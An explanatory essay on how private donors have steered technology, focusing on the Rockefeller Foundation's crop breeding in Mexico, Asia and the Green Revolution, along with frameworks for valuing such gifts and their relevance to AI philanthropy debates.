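# Philanthropic precedents for steering the direction of a technology

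## What does it mean for a donor to steer a technology, and how could anyone tell?

Private donors have paid for research and invention since at least the start of the twentieth century, and some of them changed which technology the world ended up with. A *donor* here is a private person or foundation that gives money without expecting a financial return. Writers on the subject nearly always cite two cases. One is the Rockefeller Foundation's crop breeding, which led to the Green Revolution, the steep rise in harvests in countries such as Mexico and India in the second half of the century. The other is the contraceptive pill, whose crucial early research was funded by Katharine McCormick, a women's rights advocate. *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (Karnofsky, 2012) adds humbler examples, crediting foundations with piloting the shoulder lane on American roads and backing the development of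 the pap smear.

To steer a technology is to change its *direction*, meaning which of several possible designs people develop, and for which uses and users. Direction is separate from speed. *Distorted Innovation*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), gives the example of the chemistry that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch worked out in the early twentieth century, which made possible both synthetic fertiliser and the mass production of stronger explosives. More money for the chemistry would presumably have brought both sooner, without shifting effort from one to the other.

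A gift can change whether a technology exists, when it arrives, or what form it takes. Claims about existence are the boldest and the hardest to defend, since somebody else would probably have come up with most useful and feasible inventions eventually. A claim about timing is more modest, because it says only that the donor brought the technology forward by some years. Changes of form come closest to what people mean by steering, and corn shows why they matter. American researchers have engineered corn that is toxic to the corn rootworm, a pest that costs US farmers dearly. Moscona and Sastry (2022) point out in *Inappropriate Technology* that the same corn works less well against the maize stalk borer, an African insect that destroys about a tenth of Kenya's corn each year. The value of pest-resistant corn to a Kenyan farmer therefore depends on which pest the researchers targeted.

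What a donor achieved depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the donor. That could be nothing, the same thing later, or something different. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so historians infer it from clues, such as whether other teams were close to the same result or whether other funders had already turned the work down. Economists sometimes find a better clue in geography. Moscona and Sastry found that farmers adopted more of the Green Revolution's new crop varieties, and grew more of the crops concerned, in places whose pests resembled those around the breeding centres. This is good evidence that the breeders' location shaped who benefited, but it doesn't show what the same breeders would have done with a different funder.

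*Leverage* is the size of the change a donor causes relative to the money spent. It can be large because donors seldom pay for a technology's spread. That cost usually falls to an *adopter*, meaning a company, government or profession that takes up a donor-funded result and pays for it from then on. In a published casebook of 100 admired foundation projects, Karnofsky found six in which donors had started something that customers or communities later kept going themselves, including the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield and Grameen Bank. Adopters also make credit hard to divide. Comparing the whole effect with the donor's spending alone ignores what the adopter spent.

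### Why feasible work goes unfunded

A donor is most likely to have leverage where work is *neglected*, meaning that it is feasible but neither companies nor governments fund it. The economic theory of directed technical change starts from the idea that companies' research follows expected profit. In Acemoglu's model, scientists choose between two technologies that can partly replace each other, and they work on the one from which an inventor can expect to earn more. Those earnings depend on how many buyers there are and how far the price can exceed the cost. Drug research fits the model well. In one study he reviews, a 1% larger market for a type of drug was associated with about 4% more new drugs of that type; in another, fixed-length patents shifted cancer research towards late-stage treatments and away from prevention. Expected profit does not reflect the needs of people who cannot pay.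 Medical research worldwide responds to the diseases of rich countries but not to those of poor ones, and Moscona and Sastry note that most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have no private investment in crop research. Some results also cannot be owned, and Karnofsky observes that when researchers publish a finding for everyone to use, most of the benefit goes to people other than whoever paid for it.

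Governments could fill these gaps, and often do, but they answer to voters. Politicians can lose more support than they gain by backing a taboo subject such as contraception in the 1950s, which much of the medical establishment also shunned. They have less reason to fund slow work, since a minister who approves twenty years of research will have left office before it produces results. The people who would benefit may also have little political influence. In 18 of the casebook's 100 projects the main beneficiaries were disadvantaged people, and in 8 the main beneficiary was the environment. A donor doesn't have to satisfy voters or shareholders. But other funders do move into neglected areas over time. Of the 14 projects that impressed Karnofsky most, 9 date from before 1950, and he suspects that the field has become more crowded since. US government spending on health rose from 0.26% of national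 income in 1902 to 7.06% in 2009.

Acemoglu also tries to measure how far the market's choice of direction strays from the best one. If two technologies earn the same markup over cost, and only one of them does harm that its makers do not pay for, his result reduces to this:

best mix ÷ market mix = (1 − τ)^(σ ÷ (1 − δσ))

The "mix" is the amount of the harmful technology relative to the alternative. τ is the harm as a share of the technology's value, σ measures how readily the economy substitutes one technology for the other, and δ measures how much past work in a field makes further work in it easier (path dependence). For industrial automation, he sets τ at 0.07 to represent the pay that displaced workers lose, and estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23. The ratio is then about 0.82, so a harm of 7% pushes the mix 18% away from the best one, partly because earlier patents lead to more research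 in the same field. The welfare loss is smaller, about 1% of consumption, and falls to 0.2% if only half of workers lose pay in this way. He calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

None of this shows that a donor would choose better than the market. Acemoglu himself thinks that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, and he points to the many governments that tried to pick winners and failed. A donor who backs a neglected path is also trying to pick a winner, and some paths are neglected because they are bad ideas.

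### Putting a number on a gift

For a gift that brings a result forward, a rough sum gives the value per dollar:

value per dollar = (chance of success × years gained × yearly benefit) ÷ cost

Consider a hypothetical donor who gives $2 million to a project with a 10% chance of success. Success would make a technology available 5 years sooner, and the technology is worth $100 million a year to the people who use it. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 5 × $100 million, or $50 million, which is $25 for each dollar given. All these numbers are invented.

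The answer is only as reliable as its weakest input, which is usually the years gained. If a rival team was six months behind, the same gift returns 2.5 to 1. The yearly benefit should also be net of what adopters spend. If companies must spend $60 million a year to produce the $100 million of benefit, the return falls to 10 to 1. The most common mistake is to set the chance of success at 100% once a project has worked, which raises the return to 250 to 1. Because that figure describes only what happened, it can't be used to judge whether the gift was a sensible bet when the donor made it, or whether the next one like it would be.

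The calculation also roughly covers whether a technology exists at all. A donor who made possible something that nobody else would have attempted gained the years until a rival or substitute would have appeared, which may be a long time but is rarely forever.

A change of form needs a different sum, because the technology arrives in both cases and the date may be the same. What counts is the difference between the two paths and how long it lasts:

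value per dollar = (chance of success × difference in yearly benefit × years the difference lasts) ÷ cost

Using the same $2 million and 10%, suppose the donor's design is worth $100 million a year and the design that would otherwise have prevailed is worth $80 million. If the industry stays with the first design for 20 years, the gift returns 20 to 1. If everyone would have switched to the better design within 3 years anyway, it returns 3 to 1. The return is negative if the donor has pushed the world onto the worse path, and people may disagree about which path is worse. A donor who hastens a useful technology can at least be sure the return is positive.

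The evidence is mixed on how long such differences last. Car patents show path dependence, in which past work on one kind of engine makes further work on that kind more likely. But an established design can change quickly when incentives change. Acemoglu gives the example of the Union blockade in the American Civil War, which cut British mills off from American cotton. Their spinning machines were suited to American cotton and could not handle Indian cotton. Inventors responded with a burst of new spinning patents, while weaving, which did not face the same problem, saw no such burst. A donor who wants a technology to keep its form for decades has to consider what would stop companies from changing it back.

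### How the precedents entered debates on AI

The argument that brought the Green Revolution and the pill into discussions of AI rests on expected-value calculations like these. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used both cases to argue for *hits-based giving*, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. He cautioned that the examples showed the size of the impact and not whether it was good, but later retellings tend to omit this.

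Coefficient Giving's current statement of the idea, *Hits-Based Giving*, still cites the two cases and adds a third, the March of Dimes charity's support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. It compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected number is the same, so a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe grant. *Hits-Based Giving* then argues that donors are better suited than companies or governments to fund risky projects, and that such projects are more likely to be neglected.

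AI was an early application. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2016, concedes that there is much room for debate about ranking the cause so high, but argues that a philanthropist in the organisation's position should be willing to take major risks. The organisation then looked to history for lessons. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined how donors had helped young fields of research and advocacy to grow. Muehlhauser chose the cases partly because they resembled the small field then studying the risks of advanced AI, and partly because good sources on them were available. This is a reasonable way to find useful examples, but a poor way to learn how often such efforts work.

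In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine different forms that AI tools for aircraft maintenance could take. One tool would lead untrained people through each repair, so that a mechanic's training loses its value. Another would suggest tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who needs experience to use them. They expect companies to underinvest in the second kind, because leading firms see more profit in automating expertise and because much of the AI field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities. Grant-making is among the nine policy directions they discuss.

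In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans replied that he could not tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is. His complaint also applies to calculating the effect of a change in a technology's form, since nobody can subtract one path from another without first defining both. The two maintenance tools are easy enough to distinguish, but a general-purpose AI model is harder to classify because one customer may use it to replace mechanics and another to advise them.

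### The missing failures

The most important number for judging hits-based giving is the share of bets that succeed. The famous cases can't show it, because a list of successes looks much the same whether that share is high or low. In the invented example, where a success is worth $500 million and each attempt costs $2 million, a donor only breaks even if one attempt in 250 succeeds, but if one in ten succeeds, the value produced is 25 times what the donor spends.

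Karnofsky ran into this problem when he read the casebook of 100 projects, the best history of philanthropy he had found. It included no failures and no dissenting views. It also gave credit too readily, implying, for instance, that the Rockefeller Foundation's population studies had helped to slow population growth, which he thought had stronger explanations. An often-repeated success story can then influence later giving. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research* argues that the accepted account of the Green Revolution rests on a simplistic view of how innovation reaches farmers, yet still dominates donors' thinking.

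Many of the lists also come from donors' own organisations. Open Philanthropy named seven rooms of its San Francisco office after philanthropic "wins", and Budiman (2024), in *Seven Philanthropic Wins*, tells the story behind each. The seven include both famous cases and the campaigns for cage-free eggs, for which Open Philanthropy was itself the main funder. Budiman acknowledges that the long-run benefits of deworming are uncertain. Coefficient Giving has gone somewhat further and named disappointments of its own: gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved lives, and a campaign for pandemic preparedness after which most of the proposed public money never came. These admissions are candid, but they are still a handful of examples that the donor chose, without a count of all the grants and their outcomes.

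Karnofsky found that foundations publish very little of substance about whether their work had any effect, so he did not blame the casebook's authors for what was missing.

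## How did the Rockefeller Foundation change crop breeding?

The Rockefeller Foundation was known for fighting hookworm and yellow fever, not for farming, when John Ferrell, an officer in its health division, visited Mexico in 1933. Ferrell worried about malnutrition and concluded that Mexicans could not eat better until their farms produced more. In 1935 and 1936 he and the American ambassador, Josephus Daniels, urged the foundation to start an agricultural programme there, but its leaders declined. *Food & Prosperity* (Waterhouse, 2013) attributes their later change of mind mainly to the Second World War, which by late 1940 had forced the foundation to abandon most of its work in Europe and China. The foundation published the book for its own centenary, so it isn't a neutral account, but Waterhouse openly acknowledges how little anyone had planned.

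Politics helped too. Mexico's newly elected president was friendly to the United States, and the Roosevelt administration wanted a stable southern border in wartime. It sent the vice president-elect, Henry Wallace, to the inauguration. Wallace, one of the world's leading experts on corn, spent a month touring farms, most of which produced only about ten bushels an acre. In February 1941 he told the foundation's president, Raymond Fosdick, that nothing would do more for Mexico than higher yields of corn and beans.

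Fosdick agreed to help without knowing how. He asked Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences division, and Weaver replied that he didn't know whether the foundation could do anything, but it knew how to find people who might. In the summer of 1941 the foundation sent three scientists: Elvin Stakman, a plant disease expert from Minnesota; Paul Mangelsdorf, a corn specialist from Harvard; and Richard Bradfield, a soil scientist from Cornell. They drove 5,000 miles in two months and stopped in more than a hundred places.

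Their advice in October changed the plan. Ferrell and Daniels had wanted farm demonstrations, in which advisers teach better methods on the farmers' own land. Another Rockefeller charity had paid for these in the American South a generation earlier, until the US government took them over. The three scientists objected that American advisers had fifty years of research to draw on, while Mexico had nothing comparable to pass on. They recommended "starting at the top and expanding downward" (quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center), meaning research and the training of scientists before any work with farmers. In November the foundation's officers decided to run the research themselves instead of giving the money to the Mexican government.

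In March 1943 the foundation and the Mexican government signed a short memorandum. J. George Harrar, the plant pathologist the foundation had hired to direct the programme, later admitted that "neither of us really knew what we were agreeing to". The Mexican government shared the cost from the first year. It set up the Office of Special Studies and supplied land, labour, laboratory space, money for buildings and some of the machinery and fertiliser. The foundation paid the salaries and running costs.

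The foundation's initial spending is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Seed Money*, an article from an American association of donors, gives $20,000 for a survey and then an initial grant of $192,800 in 1944. According to a second Philanthropy Roundtable account, the larger sum built and equipped a laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the Mexican government's promise to pay for buildings. That account also dates the survey money to 1943, two years after the famous drive. The $20,000 may have paid for several tours Harrar made on his own in 1943, but that is a guess. The order of magnitude looks right. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1943* (1943) lists the Mexican programme under experimental biology, where thirty projects shared about $333,000. The list also includes research on fungus flies and bread mould, and readers at the time would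 have had little reason to single out the Mexican programme as important.

### How the wheat breeding worked

Stem rust is a fungus that attacks wheat as it ripens and can ruin whole fields at once. In 1943 Harrar's team infected 700 varieties of wheat with it, sowed them in the autumn, and replanted the 500 that survived. The Mexican wheats ripened early but caught rust, while American wheats resisted rust but ripened late, so Mexican farmers needed a wheat that was both early and resistant. In 1944 Harrar brought in Norman Borlaug, a young plant pathologist from Iowa, who soon took on the job of breeding one.

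A breeder does this by crossing the two kinds. Wheat normally fertilises itself, so its offspring closely resemble it. To make a cross, the breeder removes the pollen-bearing parts from a plant of one kind and dusts it with pollen from the other. The seeds carry genes from both parents. When the plants that grow from them fertilise themselves, each of their offspring gets a different combination of those genes. Most combinations are no use, but a few plants will ripen early and resist rust. The breeder sows their seed, exposes the new plants to rust, keeps seed from the best, and repeats this until the offspring stop varying. A farmer can then save part of the harvest and sow the same wheat next year.

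Breeding wheat this way is very slow at one generation a year. Borlaug sped it up by growing two generations a year in different parts of Mexico, a method called *shuttle breeding*. He sowed in autumn near sea level at Ciudad Obregón, in the north-west, and harvested in spring. He then sowed seed from the best plants hundreds of miles away, in the highlands around Toluca, where the summers were cool enough for wheat, and harvested again in autumn. This halved the time needed for a new variety. It also broke with the normal practice of raising experimental plants in the place and season in which farmers would grow the finished variety. Harrar objected to the expense and wanted to keep the wheat work in central Mexico. The two men argued until Stakman, who had taught them both, told them they were behaving like children, and Harrar gave way.

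The two sites differed in day length as well as altitude. Many kinds of wheat flower in response to day length. At Ciudad Obregón the plants grew through winter into the lengthening days of spring, while at Toluca they ripened as the days grew shorter. A plant that depended on one pattern would do badly under the other, and Borlaug would not have kept its seed. After several rounds, the surviving plants were not very sensitive to day length and could grow at many latitudes. Borlaug had wanted to breed wheat faster, and this wide range seems to have been largely an unplanned benefit. It mattered at least as much as the speed, because wheat that had passed through both sites had a good chance of growing in India.

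By 1950 the programme had produced 12 new varieties of wheat. The foundation's scientists handed out seed informally, with some trouble from a black market, until the Ministry of Agriculture took over distribution in 1947 through a Wheat Commission. Within ten years farmers were planting the programme's seed on 90% of Mexico's wheat land. In 1956 the country stopped needing imported wheat.

All this happened with tall wheat. The short wheat for which Borlaug is famous solved a different problem. Nitrogen fertiliser makes a wheat plant produce more grain, but a tall plant with a heavy head tends to fall over, and the farmer loses much of the extra crop. Between 1954 and 1961, Borlaug crossed his Mexican wheats with descendants of Norin 10, a Japanese dwarf variety whose genes give it short straw. The resulting semi-dwarfs could carry a heavy head without falling over, and they put more of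 their growth into grain and less into stalk. Farmers could now apply much more fertiliser and harvest the extra grain.

According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, the first semi-dwarf wheat seed reached farmers in 1961, five years after Mexico became self-sufficient in wheat. Retellings often blur the two events. The Rockefeller Archive Center, for example, describes the Norin crosses and the 1956 self-sufficiency in successive sentences, as if one had led to the other. Much of the earlier gain must have come from rust resistance, better-fertilized soil and whatever else was changing on Mexican farms. The semi-dwarf wheat brought a second jump in yields, and it was the wheat taken to Asia.

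### Why corn spread more slowly

Corn was supposed to come first because it occupied about 58% of Mexico's cropland and was the staple of the national diet. Edwin Wellhausen, who led the corn work, collected more than 800 Mexican varieties and got some quick results simply by giving the best ones to farmers in regions that didn't have them. In 1948 Mexico did without corn imports for the first time in 35 years.

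Corn was harder to breed than wheat because corn plants pollinate one another, so a good plant's offspring are unpredictable. American seed companies avoided this problem with hybrids, which they make by crossing inbred lines. Hybrid corn is vigorous for one season, but plants grown from its seed do worse, so farmers have to buy new seed every year. Wellhausen's team bred hybrids too, but also made *synthetics*, which are mixed populations of good plants that farmers could resow for several years without losing much. By 1963, hybrids still covered less than 12% of Mexico's corn land, and hybrids, synthetics and selected local varieties together covered only 36%.

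The main difference was between the farmers. Wheat growers in Mexico mostly farmed larger plots for sale and could pay for irrigation and fertiliser and take the risk of a new seed, while corn growers mostly farmed small plots to feed their families and could not. The historian Deborah Fitzgerald, whose work Waterhouse draws on, argues that the programme suited the wheat growers because Americans had designed it and these were the Mexican farmers most like American ones.

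The foundation began a similar programme in Colombia at the government's request, spending $40,000 in 1949 and $135,600 in 1951. By 1960 farmers in the Cauca Valley had planted hybrids on 80% of their corn land, using seed they bought through a state-owned farm-credit bank. The valley was Colombia's most advanced farming region, so it can't fairly be compared with the whole of Mexico, but it shows that corn growers would buy seed where they had credit and a supplier.

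The foundation's scientists spread their methods by training other people. Mexico's ministry assigned about a dozen young men a year to work beside them, and by 1948 the programme had ten American scientists and 47 Mexican ones. Harrar thought that Mexican agronomists spent too much time in classrooms and looked down on fieldwork, and some of the agronomists resented the implication that they didn't know their job. Over twenty years, more than 550 graduates of Mexican agricultural colleges passed through the Office of Special Studies, and the foundation then paid for over half of them to take advanced degrees in the United States. Most of the early scholarships were given on the understanding that the holder would return to government research, so the programme was also training the people who would replace it. Staff with experience in Mexico went on to run the programmes in Colombia and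 later Chile.

### Rice and the research institutes

By the end of the 1950s Harrar had decided that running breeding programmes one country at a time was too slow. The world's population had grown from 2.5 billion to 3 billion in a decade, and he doubted that national programmes like Mexico's could keep up. The alternative was an institute that would breed one crop for a whole continent. Rice was the obvious candidate because it was the staple food of much of Asia.

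The Ford Foundation had reached the same view, and in 1959 the two foundations agreed to build the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) together. Rockefeller's trustees had argued about where to put it. Chester Bowles, a former ambassador to India, favoured India and said openly that the project could help keep the country out of the communist camp. When an officer asked scientists from several Asian countries, each ranked his own country first and most ranked the Philippines second. The institute went to Los Baños, near Manila, where the Philippine government gave it land and exempted it from taxes.

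Ford paid for most of the construction, giving $7.15 million to build the institute and $750,000 for research and training, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. Rockefeller supplied the director and several of the scientists. It also paid the whole core budget for the first five years, then split it equally with Ford. Waterhouse puts Rockefeller's share of the core budget at a little over $8 million in twelve years. These sums were much larger than the Mexican program had needed in its early years, and they paid for laboratories, experimental paddies and a collection that held more than 10,000 varieties of rice by 1965.

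IRRI's breeders applied Borlaug's solution to rice, aiming for a plant short and stiff enough to take fertiliser without falling over. They crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a dwarf from Taiwan, and by 1966 they had tested a variety, IR8, that met most of their requirements. Newspapers and farmers called it "miracle rice". The breeders later found that it was also insensitive to day length, so farmers could grow it at many latitudes and in any season. In 1967, the Philippines became self-sufficient in rice for the first time in decades.

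In October 1963 the foundation also agreed with the Mexican government to set up an international centre for wheat and corn, known by its Spanish initials as CIMMYT. The Mexican government took over the Office of Special Studies and the work of reaching Mexican farmers, while CIMMYT concentrated on breeding for other countries. In 1965, scientists in Mexico sent seed to 39 countries. CIMMYT became independent of the ministry in 1966, with its own international board.

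### India and Pakistan

The foundation had worked in India since 1956, beginning with corn. The work was as much administrative as scientific. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes four research centres, imported breeding stock, and a yearly meeting where corn scientists from across India compared results. When the short wheats arrived, India already had a national system for testing corn, which it copied for wheat and later for rice.

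In 1963 India and Pakistan asked Borlaug to review their wheat programmes with Haldore Hanson of the Ford Foundation. Borlaug sent four main varieties and more than 600 smaller samples to the Indian Agricultural Research Institute in New Delhi. They yielded over 55 bushels an acre in their first year, while Indian wheat yields had stayed at 11 or 12. The comparison probably overstates the new seed's advantage, since researchers look after their plots better than most farmers can.

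When Borlaug came back in 1965, he found thin stands of his wheat because Indian scientists had sown it without the fertiliser and weed control used in Mexico. A few plots of the same seed were thriving, and two scientists he had trained in Mexico had planted them. Much of the gain therefore depended on how farmers grew the wheat, and people who had learned the methods in person could pass on knowledge that did not come with the seed.

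India then committed itself to the whole package. The Archive Center credits Borlaug's critical report with the decision, while Waterhouse stresses a severe drought that overcame the resistance of officials and farmers. Both accounts can be true, but if the drought was the main reason, the foundation's contribution was to have the seed ready when the government became desperate enough to want it. In 1966 India bought 18,000 tons of seed wheat from Mexican farmers for over $2.5 million, then the largest seed purchase in the world. Pakistan and Turkey placed bigger orders the following year.

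Dwarf rice reached India less formally. In 1964 G. V. Chalam, of India's National Seeds Corporation, flew home from IRRI with two kilograms of a Taiwanese dwarf rice in his suitcase. The foundation's field director then imported a ton of the same seed, and in 1966 Rockefeller and Ford paid for 20 tons of IR8. Because rice and wheat breed true, farmers could multiply these small quantities themselves and trade the surplus with their neighbours.

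India's annual harvest of food grains had already grown from 51 million tons in 1950–51 to 89 million in 1964–65, before the Mexican wheat reached its farmers. By 1971 it was about 110 million tons. Pakistan became self-sufficient in wheat in 1968. That same year William Gaud, the head of the US government's aid agency, USAID, gave the "green revolution" its name. India became self-sufficient in all cereals by 1974.

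### Who paid for it

The Philanthropy Roundtable puts the foundation's total at $600 million over fifty years, an average of $12 million a year. It gives no breakdown and doesn't say whether it adjusted for inflation. The foundation spent far less than that average in the early years. Under Dean Rusk, its president for most of the 1950s, the budget for experimental biology in Latin America rose to $700,000, and about 70% of that went to agriculture. Unless the total is in much later dollars, most of the money must have come after the important choices about how to breed wheat. Dividing the total by the billion lives often credited to the Green Revolution gives 60 cents a life, but that leaves out everything governments and farmers spent.

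No comparable total exists for those other costs, but they were clearly large. One Indian order of seed wheat cost as much as Rockefeller gave to IRRI's core budget in nearly four years, and the seed was one of the cheaper items. Before the wheat arrived, the Indian government had been building dams and irrigation canals and encouraging the use of synthetic fertiliser, without which the new varieties would have done little. It also set up the National Seeds Corporation with the foundation's help. USAID and the US Department of Agriculture worked with the foundation to establish five agricultural universities in India.

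The foundation had always meant to hand the work over. By the late 1960s it was supporting four international centres, including two for tropical farming, in Colombia and Nigeria, that it had started with other foundations. Ford spent more than $14 million on construction in Nigeria alone. In April 1969 Rockefeller invited 15 aid agencies and development banks, including the World Bank and USAID, to its conference centre at Bellagio in Italy. They agreed that the four centres deserved lasting support from international donors. Two years later the World Bank and two United Nations agencies sponsored the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR), whose members met twice a year to set priorities and pledge money. It began with 28 organisations and had 39 donors by the late 1990s. CIMMYT now spends around $100 million a year, more than eight times the foundation's average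 annual spending on its entire programme, though half a century of inflation accounts for part of the gap.

Bringing in new donors was arguably the foundation's most skilful decision as a funder. A single private foundation could have stopped supporting the centres, as foundations often do when a new president wants new priorities, but dozens of governments and agencies would find it much harder to withdraw at once. The new donors also preserved the foundation's choices, since the institutes they took on already had their crops, methods and staff.

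### What kind of crops, and for whom

The foundation's scientists chose to breed for *wide adaptation*, meaning varieties that do well in many places, rather than develop a larger number that each suit one place very well. This let a few breeders in Mexico or the Philippines serve farmers across much of the world, which kept the cost per farmer low. But a variety bred for many places may not cope with the soil or insects in a particular valley. Moscona and Sastry found a link between local pests and farmers' uptake of the new varieties, which suggests that the varieties were never as widely adapted as their promoters hoped.

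The breeders also chose to select for a strong response to fertiliser and water, which largely determined who gained first. Farmers with irrigated fields and access to credit could double their harvests, while those who depended on rain and could not buy fertiliser had less to gain. Harrar acknowledged in 1967 that the seeds needed expensive inputs, irrigation, and roads to market, all of which he thought governments should provide.

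The focus on wheat, rice and corn meant that other foods received less attention. The programme in Mexico treated beans as secondary, although they were a major source of protein for people who could not afford meat. When the agencies that had met at Bellagio reviewed the world's farm research, they judged it extremely weak except on lowland tropical rice and spring bread wheat, the two crops the foundations had worked on hardest. No similar research programme existed for sorghum, millet, yams or most tropical vegetables. Several later CGIAR centres were set up to try to fill those gaps.

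The foundation also did not patent the seed and let breeders in other countries use it freely. This helps explain why the field was open to a donor. A company that sells wheat seed to a farmer may never make another sale to that farmer, who can save part of the harvest to plant the next year. American firms had invested in hybrid corn, whose seed farmers must buy every year, and a profit-seeking breeder in Mexico would have had little reason to develop synthetic varieties that a poor family could resow.

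Some of the foundation's advisers and trustees wanted a different programme. Carl Sauer, a Berkeley geographer, advised it in 1941 to treat Mexico's existing farm economy as basically sound. In 1957 a committee of trustees under Henry Allen Moe praised the results but worried that the staff relied too much on technical fixes. It asked for basic research on tropical soils, more attention to nutrition, and ecologists and anthropologists to work alongside the agronomists. In one part of Mexico, the agronomists had bulldozed ancient burial mounds to level their fields. The scientists in charge had record harvests to support their approach and mostly continued as before.

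The foundation did pay for one alternative. In 1951 Salvador Sánchez Colín, an agronomist who was governor of the State of Mexico, proposed to improve farming, health and education together in the villages of one valley. The trustees gave him $100,000 over six years, about half the reported cost of the first wheat and corn laboratory. The foundation never reported the results, so no one can tell whether his approach would have served corn growers better than new seed did.

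## How much of the Green Revolution was the foundation's doing, and could it be repeated?

Nobody has measured the Rockefeller Foundation's own contribution to the Green Revolution. Economists have measured what the new crop varieties did for poor countries and what the international breeding institutes added, but inferring the foundation's share from those estimates takes guesswork. Donors have nevertheless spent a good deal of money in the belief that they could do something similar again.

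### The world without the new varieties

The best-known study, led by the economist Robert Evenson, covered 11 food crops. He and Douglas Gollin summarised it in *Science* in 2003, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. Their 2001 paper, *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, explains the method more fully. They counted more than 8,000 new varieties that breeders in over 100 countries released between 1965 and 1998, and estimated how much farmers gained by switching to them. They put these gains into a model of world farm markets, which calculates the prices at which supply meets demand for 18 farm products. They could then run the model again without the gains.

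In one run of the model, developing countries got no benefit from crop breeding after 1965, while rich countries kept all of theirs. Food prices in 1999 were 35 to 66% higher than the actual prices. The share of young children who were malnourished was 6 to 8 percentage points higher (32 to 42 million more children), and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia. *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, a later review, puts the loss of available calories at around 11 to 13%. These losses are large but fall well short of mass starvation. In the model, higher prices lead farmers in rich countries to grow and export more, and farmers everywhere to plough more land.

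A second run kept national governments' breeding programmes and removed only the international institutes, such as the rice institute in the Philippines and the wheat and corn centre in Mexico. Developing countries still got about 60% of the Green Revolution. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that national breeders would have filled the gap by producing 25 to 50% more varieties than they did. An assessment panel of the CGIAR, the network to which the institutes belong, sponsored the study, according to Williams College's *Economists Report Prospects for a Continued Green Revolution Mixed* (2003).

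Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, relied less on a simulated market by using differences in when new varieties of each crop came out. Outside Mexico, farmers could get the new wheat and rice from about 1965, while most growers of barley, sorghum and millet had to wait until the 1980s. The timing depended more on how much breeders already knew about each crop than on any one country's prospects, so the economists could compare crops with and without new varieties in the same country and year. Yields of the two groups had moved together before the releases. Ten years after a release, yields of the crop with new varieties had risen 9% relative to the others, and after forty years they had risen 75%.

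The next step was to work out how much each country stood to gain:

gain in a country's yields = sum over all crops of (the crop's share of output beforehand × the yield gain for that crop)

Suppose rice made up 60% of a country's crops and its yield doubled, while sorghum made up the other 40% and its yield rose by 20%. The country's overall yield would rise by 68%. The actual average increase across 90 developing countries was 44% by 2010. The economists then checked whether countries with more to gain had grown richer. Countries that specialised in wheat, rice and corn had grown no faster than the rest before 1965, but their economies grew faster from about 1975.

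Somebody would probably have bred similar crops eventually, so the most useful estimate is of the effect of a delay. "Two Blades of Grass" estimates that if the Green Revolution had started ten years later, income per person in the developing world in 2010 would have been 17% lower, a loss of $1,273 each. In today's least developed countries, the loss would have been $392 each. The developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because the delay would have raised birth rates more than death rates. The total loss of income by 2010 would have been $83 trillion, about a year of world output.

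Gollin and his co-authors also calculated that incomes would have been 51% lower with no Green Revolution at all. But they call this counterfactual somewhat implausible, and the figure certainly overstates what the institutes achieved. They did not estimate the ten-year delay, but judged a delay of at least a decade "probably not unreasonable". Their calculation leaves out environmental damage and any effects through world prices and trade, which were important in the earlier model.

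In *Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research*, Alston, Pardey and Rao (2022) collected every known estimate of the economic return to CGIAR research, and to public farm research in poorer countries, and converted them into ratios of benefits to costs. The overall ratio was about 10 to 1. Two cross-checks gave similar results, one using nine studies of very large benefits and the other using the growth of farm productivity. The foreword to *The Magic of CGIAR Research* (2020) states that an advocacy group for farm research commissioned the report in which they first made the estimate, but the later version appeared in an academic journal.

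These results are hard to reconcile. Alston and colleagues put the CGIAR's spending since 1971 at about $60 billion in present value, and $83 trillion is nearly 1,400 times that. Part of the gap comes from what the studies count. Gollin and his co-authors include the income of people who left farming for better-paid work and the effect of smaller families. They also credit the institutes with the whole ten years. Studies of research returns usually count only the value of more or cheaper crops. Both estimates suggest that the research was well worth paying for, but they differ on the size of the return by a factor of more than a hundred.

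### The foundation's share

None of these studies separates the foundation's work from fertiliser, irrigation, government spending or the work of other breeders. *The Role of Vegetable Genetic Resources in Nutrition Security and Vegetable Breeding* gives figures that allow a rough split between seeds and everything else. Wheat yields in developing countries rose by 208% between 1960 and 2000, or about 2.9% a year, and better varieties account for around 1% a year of that. By this arithmetic, breeding explains roughly a third of the rise for wheat, slightly less for corn, and over 40% for rice.

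The split between the short wheat and the fertiliser shouldn't be taken too literally, because each raised harvests much less without the other. Evenson and Gollin credit breeding with more than half of the growth in farm productivity, which accounts for the extra inputs farmers used. By either estimate, the foundation can't take credit for the whole rise in harvests.

The foundation wasn't responsible for all of the breeding either. Public programmes in developing countries bred most of the new varieties. Of the varieties in the study, 36% came from a cross made at an international institute, and another 22% had an ancestor that did. The 36% falls to between 20 and 25% if varieties released in several countries are counted only once. But the institutes employed only about 4% of the developing world's wheat researchers and 3% of its corn researchers, so their contribution was large for their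 size. Evenson and Gollin estimate that the institutes' breeding material also raised national spending on breeding by 15%.

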